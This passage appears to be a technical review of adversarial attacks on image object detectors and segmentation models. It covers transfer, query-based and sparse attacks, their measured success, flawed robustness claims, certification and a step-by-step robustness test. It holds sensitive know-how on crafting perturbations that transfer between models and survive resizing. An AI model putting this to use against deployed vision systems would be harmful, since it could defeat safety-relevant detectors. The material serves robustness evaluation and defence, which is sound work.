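Because many detectors share a backbone or use similar ones, attacking the backbone's features should transfer better than attacking the final output. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) already did this with a trained generator that combined a class loss and a feature loss. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, introduced OSFD, which uses only the features. It maximises

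$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\left(F_{ij}(T(\tilde x))-k\,F_{ij}(x)\right)^2,\qquad k=3$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ is the altered one, and $F_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $N_i$ feature values at stage $i$ of the backbone. $T$ is a random rotation or resizing followed by a blur, and the attack applies it only to the altered image.

Suppose a feature has the value 10 on a dog, 2 at the dog's edge and 0 in the background. Multiplying these clean values by k = 3 gives 30, 6 and 0. The altered image starts with roughly the original features, so the attack widens the gap between 10 and 30 by pushing the 10 down. The slope of the squared gap is 2 × (10 − 30) = −40 on the dog, compared with −8 at the edge and 0 in the background, so the attack suppresses the object's features most strongly. With a multiplier of k = 1, all the gaps and slopes would start near zero,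 and the attack would have little information about which way to change the features.

The transformation $T$ makes the attack amplify features around the object. If a small rotation moves the edge's value of 2 onto a background position, the attack compares it with 0 and pushes it up. The rotation is at most 7 degrees and the enlargement at most 10%, so most of the object still overlaps its original position. The detector usually loses the original box and reports several false ones nearby.

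Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 VOC images with a perturbation limit of 5/255 and 200 steps. The table gives the mean mAP (the COCO average) on the seven detectors that each attack did not use as its surrogate. Scores on clean images ranged from 52.1 to 71.7. NRDM is an older feature attack that amounts to setting k = 1. Both NRDM and TOG used momentum and random resizing, two standard ways to improve transfer.

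| Surrogate | TOG | NRDM | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 11.8 |
| VFNet, ResNet-50 | 21.5 | 13.8 | 4.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 13.0 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin | 12.3 | 12.3 | 5.4 |

OSFD depends heavily on its transformations. Without them, the attack built on Faster R-CNN reduced mean mAP only to 19.5, while TOG reduced it to 13.0. The factor k also matters. When OSFD used NRDM's aids instead of its own transformations, it reduced mean mAP to 5.8, compared with 14.7 for NRDM.

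### EBAD: reweight the surrogates

Adding the losses of several surrogates works badly if one loss is much larger than the others. For targeted attacks, Cai and colleagues found that YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's, so the plain sum hardly attacked Faster R-CNN at all. EBAD first gives each of the N surrogates the weight

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j}{N\,L_i}$$

With losses of 60 and 1, the weights are 61/120 = 0.51 and 61/2 = 30.5, so each surrogate contributes 30.5 to the total.

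EBAD then uses the target's outputs to adjust the weights. It raises or lowers one weight, rebuilds the perturbation with PGD on the surrogates, and measures the target's loss on the new image. It keeps the value that gave the lowest loss and moves on to the next weight. This takes few queries but a lot of computation, because each new weight value requires another full attack on the surrogates.

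The table gives average success rates on five unseen detectors, calculated from the paper's VOC results with a limit of 10/255.

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, no queries | 9.8% |
| Equal weights at the start, up to 5 queries | 24.2% |
| Balanced weights, no queries | 27.9% |
| Balanced weights, up to 5 queries | 48.7% |
| CAA | 27.2% |

Balancing the weights matches CAA without any queries. Using more surrogates also helps. With five queries, going from one surrogate to five raised the attack's success rate from 31.3% to 68.9% on RetinaNet and from 10.6% to 53.2% on DETR, though the fifth surrogate added little.

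EBAD makes the strong assumption that the attacker can read the target's loss, so Winter and colleagues call it a grey-box attack. A service that returns only final boxes doesn't reveal its training loss, so the attacker would have to approximate it from those boxes.

### Searching with squares and rectangles

An attacker without a surrogate can search at random. Square Attack, originally written for classifiers, changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it helps. For example, it keeps a square that lowers a dog's score from 0.80 to 0.78, then discards the next one if that raises the score to 0.79. The search is much easier when the detector returns scores, because with labels alone the attacker sees no progress until the box disappears.

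The parallel rectangle flip attack (PRFA) adapts this idea to detectors. It changes several rectangles at once, concentrating on critical points around the objects. Spreading the changes out makes it less likely that a nearby box will replace one the attack has suppressed. A third method, Sparse-RS, changes only a few pixels but can change them by any amount.

### BlackCAtt: search only where the detection depends on the pixels

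BlackCAtt, which *Out-of-the-box* introduced in December 2025, first looks for a small set of pixels that still produces the detection when everything else is masked. It covers parts of the image to rank the pixels by their effect on the detection, then uses the ranking to find the set. On YOLOv11, about 62% of these sets lay at least partly outside the object's box.

The attack then perturbs only pixels in this set. Two versions need only the labels and boxes. One adds noise to the highest-ranked pixels, and the other adds smooth spots of noise around up to 15 peaks in the ranking. With LPIPS limited to 0.05, they removed 28% to 33% of detections on YOLOv11, compared with 10% for noise around the edge of the box.

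BlackCAtt can also restrict other attacks to the chosen pixels. The table shows success rates on YOLOv11 before and after this restriction. Square Attack and PRFA had an L2 limit equivalent to a root-mean-square change of 4 grey levels, and Sparse-RS could change 0.5% of the image.

| Attack | Remove a detection | Change its label | Add a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% → 24.0% | 5.4% → 1.3% | 79.2% → 70.4% |
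| PRFA | 17.7% → 11.2% | 0.2% → 0.3% | 55.6% → 56.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 76.9% → 64.1% | 5.6% → 3.2% | 88.2% → 73.7% |

For Square Attack, the restriction cut the average share of pixels changed in removal attacks from 98.7% to 7.2%. The L2 limit stayed the same, so the attack can change those pixels more. If it uses the whole limit, it changes them by about 15 grey levels, compared with 4 when it changes every pixel in the image.

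BlackCAtt needs about 2,125 extra model calls per image to find its pixel set. In removal attacks, Sparse-RS needed an average of 432 queries by itself and 268 when restricted to that set, but the initial search brings the total to about 2,400. For a single attack, BlackCAtt therefore makes the change smaller but needs many more queries. An attacker can reuse the pixel set for several attacks on the same image.

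A small set of pixels that is *sufficient* for a detection may not be *necessary* for it. If a dog's head and its legs are each enough for the label "dog", the detector can still use the legs after an attack changes the head. *Out-of-the-box* suggests this may explain some of the failures.

The main tests used only images with one detection. On images with several, Square Attack's removal rate on YOLOv11 was 4.4%, and the best BlackCAtt version reached 16.0%. It was also harder to remove detections from RT-DETR. On single-detection images, Square Attack removed 8.1% of them and Sparse-RS 18.0%. RT-DETR's confidence may explain this more than its transformer does, since about 93% of its detections in the pixel analysis scored at least 0.85, compared with 49% of YOLOv11's. However, Square Attack added a false detection to RT-DETR's output on 93.9% of images.

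### Segmentation models

EBAD also works on segmentation, where balancing matters less because the surrogates all use cross-entropy and their losses are similar in size. Cai and colleagues attacked four models on Cityscapes with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The surrogates all had ResNet-50 backbones, and none was a target. The table gives mIoU after untargeted attacks. DS is an earlier transfer attack, run here with a single PSPNet as its surrogate.

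| Attack | Queries | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.92 | 78.28 | 79.12 | 77.12 |
| PGD built on PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 3.43 (white-box) | 24.18 | 5.05 | 25.74 |
| DS built on PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 0 | 0.82 (white-box) | 8.04 | 1.36 | 9.00 |
| EBAD, six surrogates | 0 | 3.62 | 4.91 | 4.02 | 4.84 |
| EBAD, six surrogates | 20 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

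In the PGD row, the attack's success depended heavily on the backbone. The perturbation worked almost as well on DeepLabV3 as on the PSPNet it was built on when both used ResNet-50. On a PSPNet with ResNet-101, the mIoU after the attack was about five times as high. Using several surrogates nearly removed this gap, even though none had a ResNet-101 backbone.

Queries matter more when the attacker wants a particular label. Cai and colleagues tried to give an unlikely label to the whole region covered by the largest class in each scene, often road or buildings. With five surrogates and no queries, 52% of the region's pixels received that label on the two ResNet-50 models, compared with 24% and 16% on the two ResNet-101 models. After 20 queries, the rates rose to 89% to 93% on the ResNet-50 models and 69% to 70% on the ResNet-101 models. In the untargeted tests, most of the benefit came from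 the first three or four queries.

These are very low query counts, but the attack again uses the target's loss values. All four targets are convolutional networks from closely related families, so the results don't show whether 20 queries would be enough for a transformer such as SegFormer.

One image can fool both a detector and a segmentation model if the surrogates used to create it include both kinds of model. Against RetinaNet and PSPNet, this joint attack succeeded 60% to 70% of the time on both tasks with a perturbation limit of 10/255, and more than 80% of the time at 20/255. Perturbations built only on detectors had little effect on PSPNet, and those built only on segmentation models had almost none on RetinaNet.

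### The 2026 comparison on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues ran CAA, EBAD, OSFD and Phantom Sponges on the same seven detectors in February 2026. The detectors were trained on COCO and tested on the VOC 2007 test set, and the metric was mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first row of the table gives clean mAP, and the other rows give the relative drop in mAP under each attack, in percent. An asterisk means the attack used that detector's gradients.

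| Attack | YOLOv3, DarkNet-53 | FCOS, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | DETR, ResNet-50 | Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | YOLOX-l, CSPNet | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean mAP) | 75.8 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 89.6 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 83.8* | 17.7 | 89.0* | 23.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 92.1* | 41.2 | 95.7* | 54.7 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| EBAD, tuned on YOLOv3 | 74.5* | 39.0 | 72.5* | 53.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
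| EBAD, tuned on Faster R-CNN | 69.3* | 36.0 | 67.1* | 47.4 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| OSFD, from YOLOv3 | 91.3* | 92.6 | 90.7 | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
| OSFD, from Faster R-CNN | 70.4 | 96.7 | 95.7* | 93.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 15.4 |
| OSFD, from Mask R-CNN | 67.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 | 99.4* | 76.1 | 40.2 |
| Phantom Sponges | 16.0* | 18.8 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 2.3 |

(EBAD's ε is 30 throughout.)

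OSFD built on YOLOv3 cut mAP by at least 84% on six detectors but by only 27.3% on DINO. The version built on Mask R-CNN cut DINO's mAP by 40.2%, to about 54, according to the paper's table, although the text gives 27.3% as the largest drop on DINO. No attack other than OSFD reduced DINO's mAP by more than 5%.

Much of OSFD's damage to DINO seems to come from false or badly ranked boxes. The version built on Mask R-CNN lowered AP-loc by 43.4% but CSR by only 18.5%, so DINO's highest-scoring matching box still had the right label for about 79% of the objects.

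EBAD's low scores on DINO also leave open how well DINO would resist queries, because they measure only how well finished perturbations transfer. Winter and colleagues used queries to tune EBAD on one of its own surrogates, YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, and then transferred the result to DINO, whereas a real attacker would tune it on DINO directly.

Computing time also differs. On a TITAN RTX graphics card, each image took 17 seconds with EBAD, 44 with OSFD and 84 with CAA.

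### Why do attacks transfer so poorly to DINO?

Winter and colleagues describe the result as a gap between convolutional networks and transformers, but their table doesn't fit this well. DETR has a transformer but loses about 90% of its mAP under every version of OSFD. Mask R-CNN has a transformer backbone, yet OSFD built on convolutional detectors cuts its mAP by 78% to 86%. YOLOX has no transformer, and it withstands CAA and EBAD slightly better than Mask R-CNN does.

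The backbone explains more of the variation in transfer. OSFD transfers almost completely between the Faster R-CNN surrogate and DETR, which both use ResNet-50. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the attack built on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 reduced the four targets with a ResNet-50 backbone to at most 0.4 mAP, but left Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone at 7.7 and YOLOX at 14.4. The most effective of the three surrogates against DINO was the one whose backbone, like DINO's, is from the Swin family.

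However, Swin-T is much smaller than Swin-L, and DINO also differs in its detection layers and training. Large Swin backbones are usually pre-trained on more images than small ones, which could give them different features. Among the five detectors that CAA and EBAD did not use as surrogates, the three with the highest clean mAP were also the hardest to attack, so whatever makes a detector accurate may also make attacks harder to transfer to it. The comparison includes only one model of this kind, so it can't separate these explanations. A better test would keep DINO's detection layers fixed and vary the backbone's type, size and pre-training one at a time.

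The most obvious surrogate left untested is another DINO. Winter and colleagues point out that the published code for these attacks relies on older software that doesn't include detectors like DINO. Attacks that use DINO's own gradients bring its mAP close to zero, so neither 27.3% nor 40.2% measures its robustness.

### Two failures that make a model look robust

Winter and colleagues left TOG and AFOG out of the main comparison because both had failed preliminary tests. They built TOG perturbations for the YOLOv3 that comes with TOG's code and tried them on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software framework.

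| YOLOv3 version | Clean mAP | Untargeted | Fabrication | Vanishing | Most likely label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG's own | 78.72 | 1.88 | 37.09 | 17.22 | 20.53 | 16.44 |
| MMDetection | 75.84 | 59.47 | 68.15 | 66.87 | 70.24 | 69.68 |

Two implementations of the same design can differ in code, weights and image preprocessing, and the test doesn't show which of these mattered. Knowing that a product uses "YOLOv3" is therefore not enough to build a strong attack with TOG. Even on TOG's own model, the vanishing attack left an mAP of 17.22, far above the 0.31 that Chow and colleagues reported, so a tester should first check that an attack reproduces its published result.

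AFOG was built to attack DETR, but it failed on that model once the attacked image was resized. With a perturbation limit of 30/255, it reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23 when the detector received the image at the size the attack had used. When Winter and colleagues resized the image back to its original dimensions, mAP was 66.56. The low scores that Yahn reported for AFOG may therefore not hold for a system that resizes ordinary image files itself.

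Resizing can erase a perturbation because it blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 grey levels and lowers the next by 8, shrinking the image by half can average the two changes to zero. JPEG compression also discards fine detail, and Liao and colleagues found that it weakened DAG. DAG also transferred very poorly to CenterNet and SSD300.

To catch both problems, a tester can save the perturbed image at its original size and in the usual file format, then run it through the complete system. If the attack stops working, the tester can include the resizing in the attack. Resizing is differentiable, so PGD can compute the gradient with respect to the original image and search for changes that survive resizing. An attacker who doesn't know the exact input size can average the gradient over several sizes.

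## Testing a segmentation model that is said to be robust

Claims that a segmentation model resists attack have often been wrong. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Arnab, Miksik and Torr compared architectures using FGSM and PGD on the cross-entropy loss and reported that some were more robust than others. PGD with that loss is a weak attack on segmentation models. Matyasko and colleagues cite the study as a source of the mistaken belief that these models are inherently harder to fool than classifiers.

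*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models, and almost all of them failed completely at 8/255. Under an l2 limit, more accurate models tended to be more robust, and large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept part of their score. Those attacks ran for only 20 steps, so these scores may be too high. Architecture may therefore affect robustness, but it doesn't protect an ordinary model at 8/255.

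### Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images

The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that keep the loss low under the worst perturbation δ:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Each training step runs a short attack on the current model and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. With an attack of k steps, training takes about k + 1 times as much compute as standard training.

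Two well-known training methods, DDC-AT (Xu, Zhao and Jia, 2021) and the one from *SegPGD* (2022), used attacked images for only half of each batch. The results looked excellent, because the models lost little accuracy on clean images and held up much better than ordinary models under short attacks.

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, tried longer attacks and a new attack, CIRA+, which raises the cross-entropy loss and pushes the backbone's features towards a random direction. The table gives mIoU for PSPNet on Cityscapes with a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255.

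| Attack | Ordinary model | DDC-AT | PGD training, half attacked | PGD training, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 71.7 | 69.0 | 42.5 |
| PGD, 6 steps | 2.1 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 19.0 |
| PGD, 120 steps | 0.6 | 14.3 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
| CIRA+, 120 steps | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Worst of five attacks per image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 10.1 |

DDC-AT looks more robust than the model trained only on attacked images when tested with PGD alone, but it has almost no robustness under CIRA+. Halmosi and Jelasity attribute this to gradient obfuscation, in which misleading gradients keep the attack from finding damaging perturbations that still exist. Results with ALMAProx also hint at this. On many images, ALMAProx found no perturbation of any size that made the half-and-half models misclassify 99% of the pixels, yet it found such perturbations for the models trained only on attacked images,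 which are harder to fool overall.

Croce and colleagues also found that DDC-AT was not robust on PASCAL VOC, even with perturbations of only 2/255. CosPGD left 7.1% of pixels correctly classified. SegPGD left 3.9%, which would already be a poor result for a defence, and SEA, their ensemble of attacks, left 0.2%.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) is the broadest retest. Its ensemble of ten attacks at 8/255 reduced pixel accuracy to 0.51% or less in all twelve half-and-half models.

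The evidence against DDC-AT is more direct than that against SegPGD training, because Halmosi and colleagues had the original DDC-AT weights but had to train their own SegPGD models with the published code. Their SegPGD-trained PSPNet for VOC scored 51.6% mIoU on clean images, while the original paper reported 74.5%. The original evaluation used more lenient scoring for clean images, but the two models may still differ.

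Half-and-half training did have some effect, which is visible at much smaller budgets. The table gives PSPNet's pixel accuracy under TsallisPGD, as measured by Matyasko and colleagues.

| Budget | VOC, ordinary | VOC, DDC-AT | Cityscapes, ordinary | Cityscapes, DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 32.4 | 67.0 | 7.2 | 62.9 |
| 0.5/255 | 4.3 | 28.1 | 0.2 | 27.3 |
| 1/255 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 4.1 |

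The advantage is large for perturbations of a quarter of a grey level but nearly gone at one full level. An 8-bit image file cannot store a change smaller than one level, so the advantage has little practical value.

New defences, such as EroSeg-AT from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026), still train on both clean and attacked images. The paper tests EroSeg-AT only with PGD and CW, an older attack designed for classifiers. On VOC, the DeepLabV3 model trained this way scored 39.9% mIoU after 10 steps of PGD and 26.6% after 20, so the score was still falling quickly when the test stopped. The paper reports no results for its own, stronger EroSeg attack on the hardened models, so its claim of improved robustness is unproven.

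### A model that kept its robustness

Croce and colleagues trained only on images attacked with a budget of 4/255, and started from a backbone that others had already hardened as an ImageNet classifier. The table compares versions of their UPerNet model with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on VOC. The last three columns give pixel accuracy on images attacked with SEA.

| Starting backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
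|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |

Training without clean images is not enough to make a model robust. The model in the first row was trained this way, but in a short run with a weak attack, and it had no robustness at 8/255. The robust backbone mainly saves time. With five attack steps, 50 epochs from a robust backbone did as well as 300 from an ordinary one. Croce and colleagues also tried training with the losses that make their attacks strong, but found no improvement over cross-entropy.

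Newer attacks have lowered the 71.7% figure by only half a point. The ten-attack test left 71.8% on the same model, although it prepared the images slightly differently. TsallisPGD left 72.8%, and a combination of several TsallisPGD runs left 71.2%.

However, all of these attacks use the model's gradients, so they could all miss the same weaknesses. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may overestimate robustness if a defence hides its gradients, but say this is rarely a problem after adversarial training. The half-and-half models in the Cityscapes table appear to be an exception.

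The recipe also works less well on harder data. On ADE20K, a dataset with many more classes, the same design classified 26.4% of pixels correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 70.5% on clean images.

### Small objects and the two kinds of mIoU

Pixel accuracy and the usual mIoU both give large objects more influence than small ones. The usual, class-wise mIoU adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for each class c over all N images before dividing:

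$$\text{class-wise mIoU}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\sum_n TP_{cn}}{\sum_n\left(TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}\right)}$$

Image-wise mIoU computes a score for each image and then averages the scores:

$$\text{image-wise mIoU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|C_n|}\sum_{c\in C_n}\frac{TP_{cn}}{TP_{cn}+FP_{cn}+FN_{cn}}$$

Here $C_n$ contains the classes that occur in the true or predicted map of image n. A class that occurs in neither would give 0/0, so the average has to leave it out.

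Suppose two images have 10,000 pixels each. One contains a large bird of 5,000 pixels and the other a small bird of 100 pixels. An attack makes the model label one of the birds as background and leaves every other label correct.

| Bird that disappears | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.5% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Large | 75% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

When the small bird disappears, the class-wise IoU for "bird" is still 5,000/5,100, or 0.98, although the model has missed one of the two birds. The image-wise score gives the second image half the weight. In that image, the IoU is 0 for "bird" and 0.99 for "background", for an average of 0.495.

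Halmosi and colleagues computed both scores for models trained on VOC. Each cell gives the clean score followed by the score under their ten attacks.

| Model | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ordinary | 91.9 → 0.0 | 68.9 → 0.0 | 70.7 → 0.0 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD training, all attacked | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 36.1 → 13.3 |
| UPerNet, robust backbone | 92.8 → 71.8 | 72.1 → 32.8 | 74.1 → 13.2 |

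The robust-backbone model's class-wise mIoU under attack is more than five times that of the SegPGD-trained model, but the two are level on image-wise mIoU. Halmosi and colleagues attribute this to a size bias, in which the robust-backbone model stays accurate on large objects but not on small ones. Their example images support this, as small birds disappear completely from the segmentation while a large one mostly remains.

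But the loss of small objects probably doesn't explain the whole drop to 13.2. In the two-bird example, the image that lost its only bird still scored 0.495 because its background remained correct. The formula suggests that wrongly predicted classes also lower the score, because a class predicted in an image where it doesn't occur has an IoU of 0 there, however few pixels it covers. If an attack adds a few stray pixels of three wrong classes to an otherwise perfect segmentation of a bird image, the image's score falls from 1 to about 0.4, while the class-wise score may hardly change.

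A tester who cares about small objects should group the ground-truth objects by size and report the share of each group's pixels that the model still labels correctly under attack. This also catches cases where a small pedestrian disappears next to a large one in the same image, which image-wise mIoU misses.

### Why background pixels need separate attention

Some evaluations ignore every pixel whose true class is "background". An attack can then make the model label background pixels as "person" without lowering the score. If the real person in the image stays correctly labelled, "person" still gets an IoU of 1. Croce and colleagues object that a real attacker would not spare the background, so they treat it as an ordinary class in training and testing.

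Including the background causes a different problem, because it makes up 74% of the pixels in the VOC validation set. A program that labelled every pixel "background" would have 74% pixel accuracy under any attack, higher than the robust-backbone model's 71.8%. Its class-wise mIoU would be only 3.5% (0.74/21). The SegPGD-trained model in the previous table scored 79.1% accuracy on clean images, only five points more than this program would.

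The effect of leaving out the background also depends on the measure. When Halmosi and colleagues excluded background pixels, the robust-backbone model's pixel accuracy under attack fell from 71.8% to 53.0%, but its class-wise mIoU rose from 32.8% to 43.1%. Accuracy fell because objects were easier to attack than background. The mIoU probably rose because background pixels misclassified as objects no longer counted. The SegPGD-trained model's accuracy fell from 46.2% to 9.1%, so most of its apparent robustness came from the background.

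Testers should therefore include the background in the attack and in the main scores, and then report accuracy on the objects separately. (The image-wise scores without background are hard to interpret, since they fall to about 43% even for ordinary models on clean images.)

### Certificates

An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within a stated size can do more than a certain amount of damage. The two practical certification methods for segmentation limit the l2 norm of the perturbation, whereas most attack results use the l-infinity norm.

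Randomised smoothing replaces the model's answer with a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the model on each copy, and gives each pixel its most frequent class. If that class has a probability of at least τ under noise with standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can change the pixel's label in the ideal vote over all possible noise. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.1 requires a probability of 0.69, and a radius of 0.17 requires 0.80. The guarantee covers the vote but not the original model's answer.

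The program has to estimate these probabilities for every pixel from a limited number of noisy copies. If a class has a true probability of 0.8, 60 copies would all agree on it by chance about 1.5 times in a million, which is too often for an image with a million pixels. With 120 copies, the chance is about two in a trillion.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced SegCertify, which limits the probability that any certificate in the image is wrong, for example to 0.1%, and gives no answer for pixels that are too uncertain.

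The other method builds the guarantee into the network. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, trained a version of DeepLabV3 with this property. To change a pixel's label, an attacker has to close the gap m between its two highest logits. The cheapest way is to lower one and raise the other by m/2, which is a change of m/√2 in l2 norm. The input must therefore change by at least

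$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

An attacker can change the labels of several pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². Suppose L = 1 and four correct pixels have gaps of 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.50. Their squared radii are 0.005, 0.0098, 0.02 and 0.125. With ε = 0.1, the squared budget is 0.01, which is enough to change either of the first two pixels but not both. At least three of the four pixels stay correct, so the certified accuracy is 75%. The same calculation works for any number of pixels if they are sorted by radius and counted from the smallest up until the budget runs out.

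Massena and colleagues compared the methods on Cityscapes images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, using an A100 graphics card. They counted a pixel as wrong if the method gave no answer for it, and ran SegCertify on only 100 images because it is slow.

| l2 radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, 60 noisy copies | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
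| 0.1 | SegCertify, 80 noisy copies | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 60 noisy copies | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, 120 noisy copies | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify, but SegCertify certifies more pixels if it uses enough noisy copies of the image. A later smoothing method, LocalizedLP, needed about 20 minutes per image. The Lipschitz approach also rules out ordinary transformers, because standard attention layers are not Lipschitz.

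These radii are tiny. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l2 norm of 0.1 allows about 650 of the image's 3.1 million colour values to change by one grey level each. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an l2 norm of about 56, more than 500 times the 0.1 radius. A certificate at 0.1 or 0.17 therefore can't support a claim of robustness at 8/255.

High certified accuracy on street scenes does not always extend to other tasks. On a dataset of polyps in endoscopy images, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that a perturbation of radius 0.1 would hide at most 61% of the polyp pixels. The true worst case may be less severe, because the calculation includes output changes that no change to the image could produce.

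### A test procedure

1. Reproduce the published clean score, then process clean and attacked images in the same way. The original tests of DDC-AT and SegPGD training averaged predictions over overlapping crops, and averaged in mirrored copies only for clean images. If the deployed system averages crops, compute the attack's gradient through the averaging.
2. Run the attacks on an ordinary model of the same design. If it doesn't fall to nearly zero at 8/255, look for a fault in the attack code.
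3. Choose several budgets, including the one in the claim and one large enough to bring accuracy to about zero.
4. Run SEA and TsallisPGD for 300 steps at each budget. Add an attack that targets the backbone's features, such as CIRA+, since this is what exposed DDC-AT. Keep the most damaging result for each image.
5. Double the number of steps on a sample of images, and repeat until the scores stop falling.
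6. Try perturbations that don't rely on the model's own gradients, such as ones built on the ordinary model from step 2, and a query attack if time allows. If they do more damage than the white-box attacks, the model's gradients are misleading.
7. Report pixel accuracy and both kinds of mIoU, along with accuracy on the objects alone and by object size. Compare pixel accuracy with the share of the most common class.
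8. Report any certificate separately, with its norm, radius and probability of error.

Several signs suggest that a published test was too weak:

- The score drops sharply between the last two step counts, as it did for EroSeg-AT.
- The only attacks are PGD with cross-entropy or the attack used in training.
- One attack does far more damage than the others. The 14.3% that PGD left on DDC-AT meant little once CIRA+ had left 0.5%.
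- Accuracy stays well above zero at very large budgets, or a minimum-perturbation attack fails on many images at any size.
- The model is as accurate as an ordinary one on clean images after cheap training. This is only a reason to test harder, because the robust-backbone model also lost less than one point of clean accuracy.
- The paper gives only pixel accuracy on a dataset that is mostly background.

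## Testing a detector that is said to be robust

Adversarial training is harder to apply to a detector than to a segmentation model, because a detector's training loss has one term for the class and another for the box, and a change to the image that raises one can lower the other.

### Two losses that pull in different directions

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the classification and localization losses on SSD, a one-stage detector. An attack on either loss also damaged the other task, because both tasks share a backbone. But the two gradients differed in size and often in direction.

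Suppose an image has three pixel values. Brightening each one by one grey level changes the class loss by +3, +1 and +2 respectively, and the location loss by −1, −2 and +2. The table shows the effect of three attacks that each move every value by one level.

| Attack on | Changes | Class loss | Location loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | +1, −1, +1 | +4 | +3 | +7 |
| Class loss | +1, +1, +1 | +6 | −1 | +5 |
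| Location loss | −1, −1, +1 | −2 | +5 | +3 |

An attack on the total loss raises the total most, but it raises each term less than an attack on that term alone would. A detector trained only on images from this attack is not trained against the strongest attack on either task.

Zhang and Wang's remedy, MTD, makes two attacked versions of each training image, one for each loss term, using a single gradient step per version. It then trains on the version with the higher total loss, which in the example is the class attack. Over many images, this trains the detector on strong attacks of both kinds. They tested MTD on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

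| Training images | Clean mAP | Attack on class loss | Attack on location loss | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Total loss attacked | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Class loss attacked | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Location loss attacked | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD did better than training on the total loss in every column, but it lowered clean mAP by 24 points. Training on class attacks protected against location attacks better than training on location attacks did, so the two tasks can't be hardened independently.

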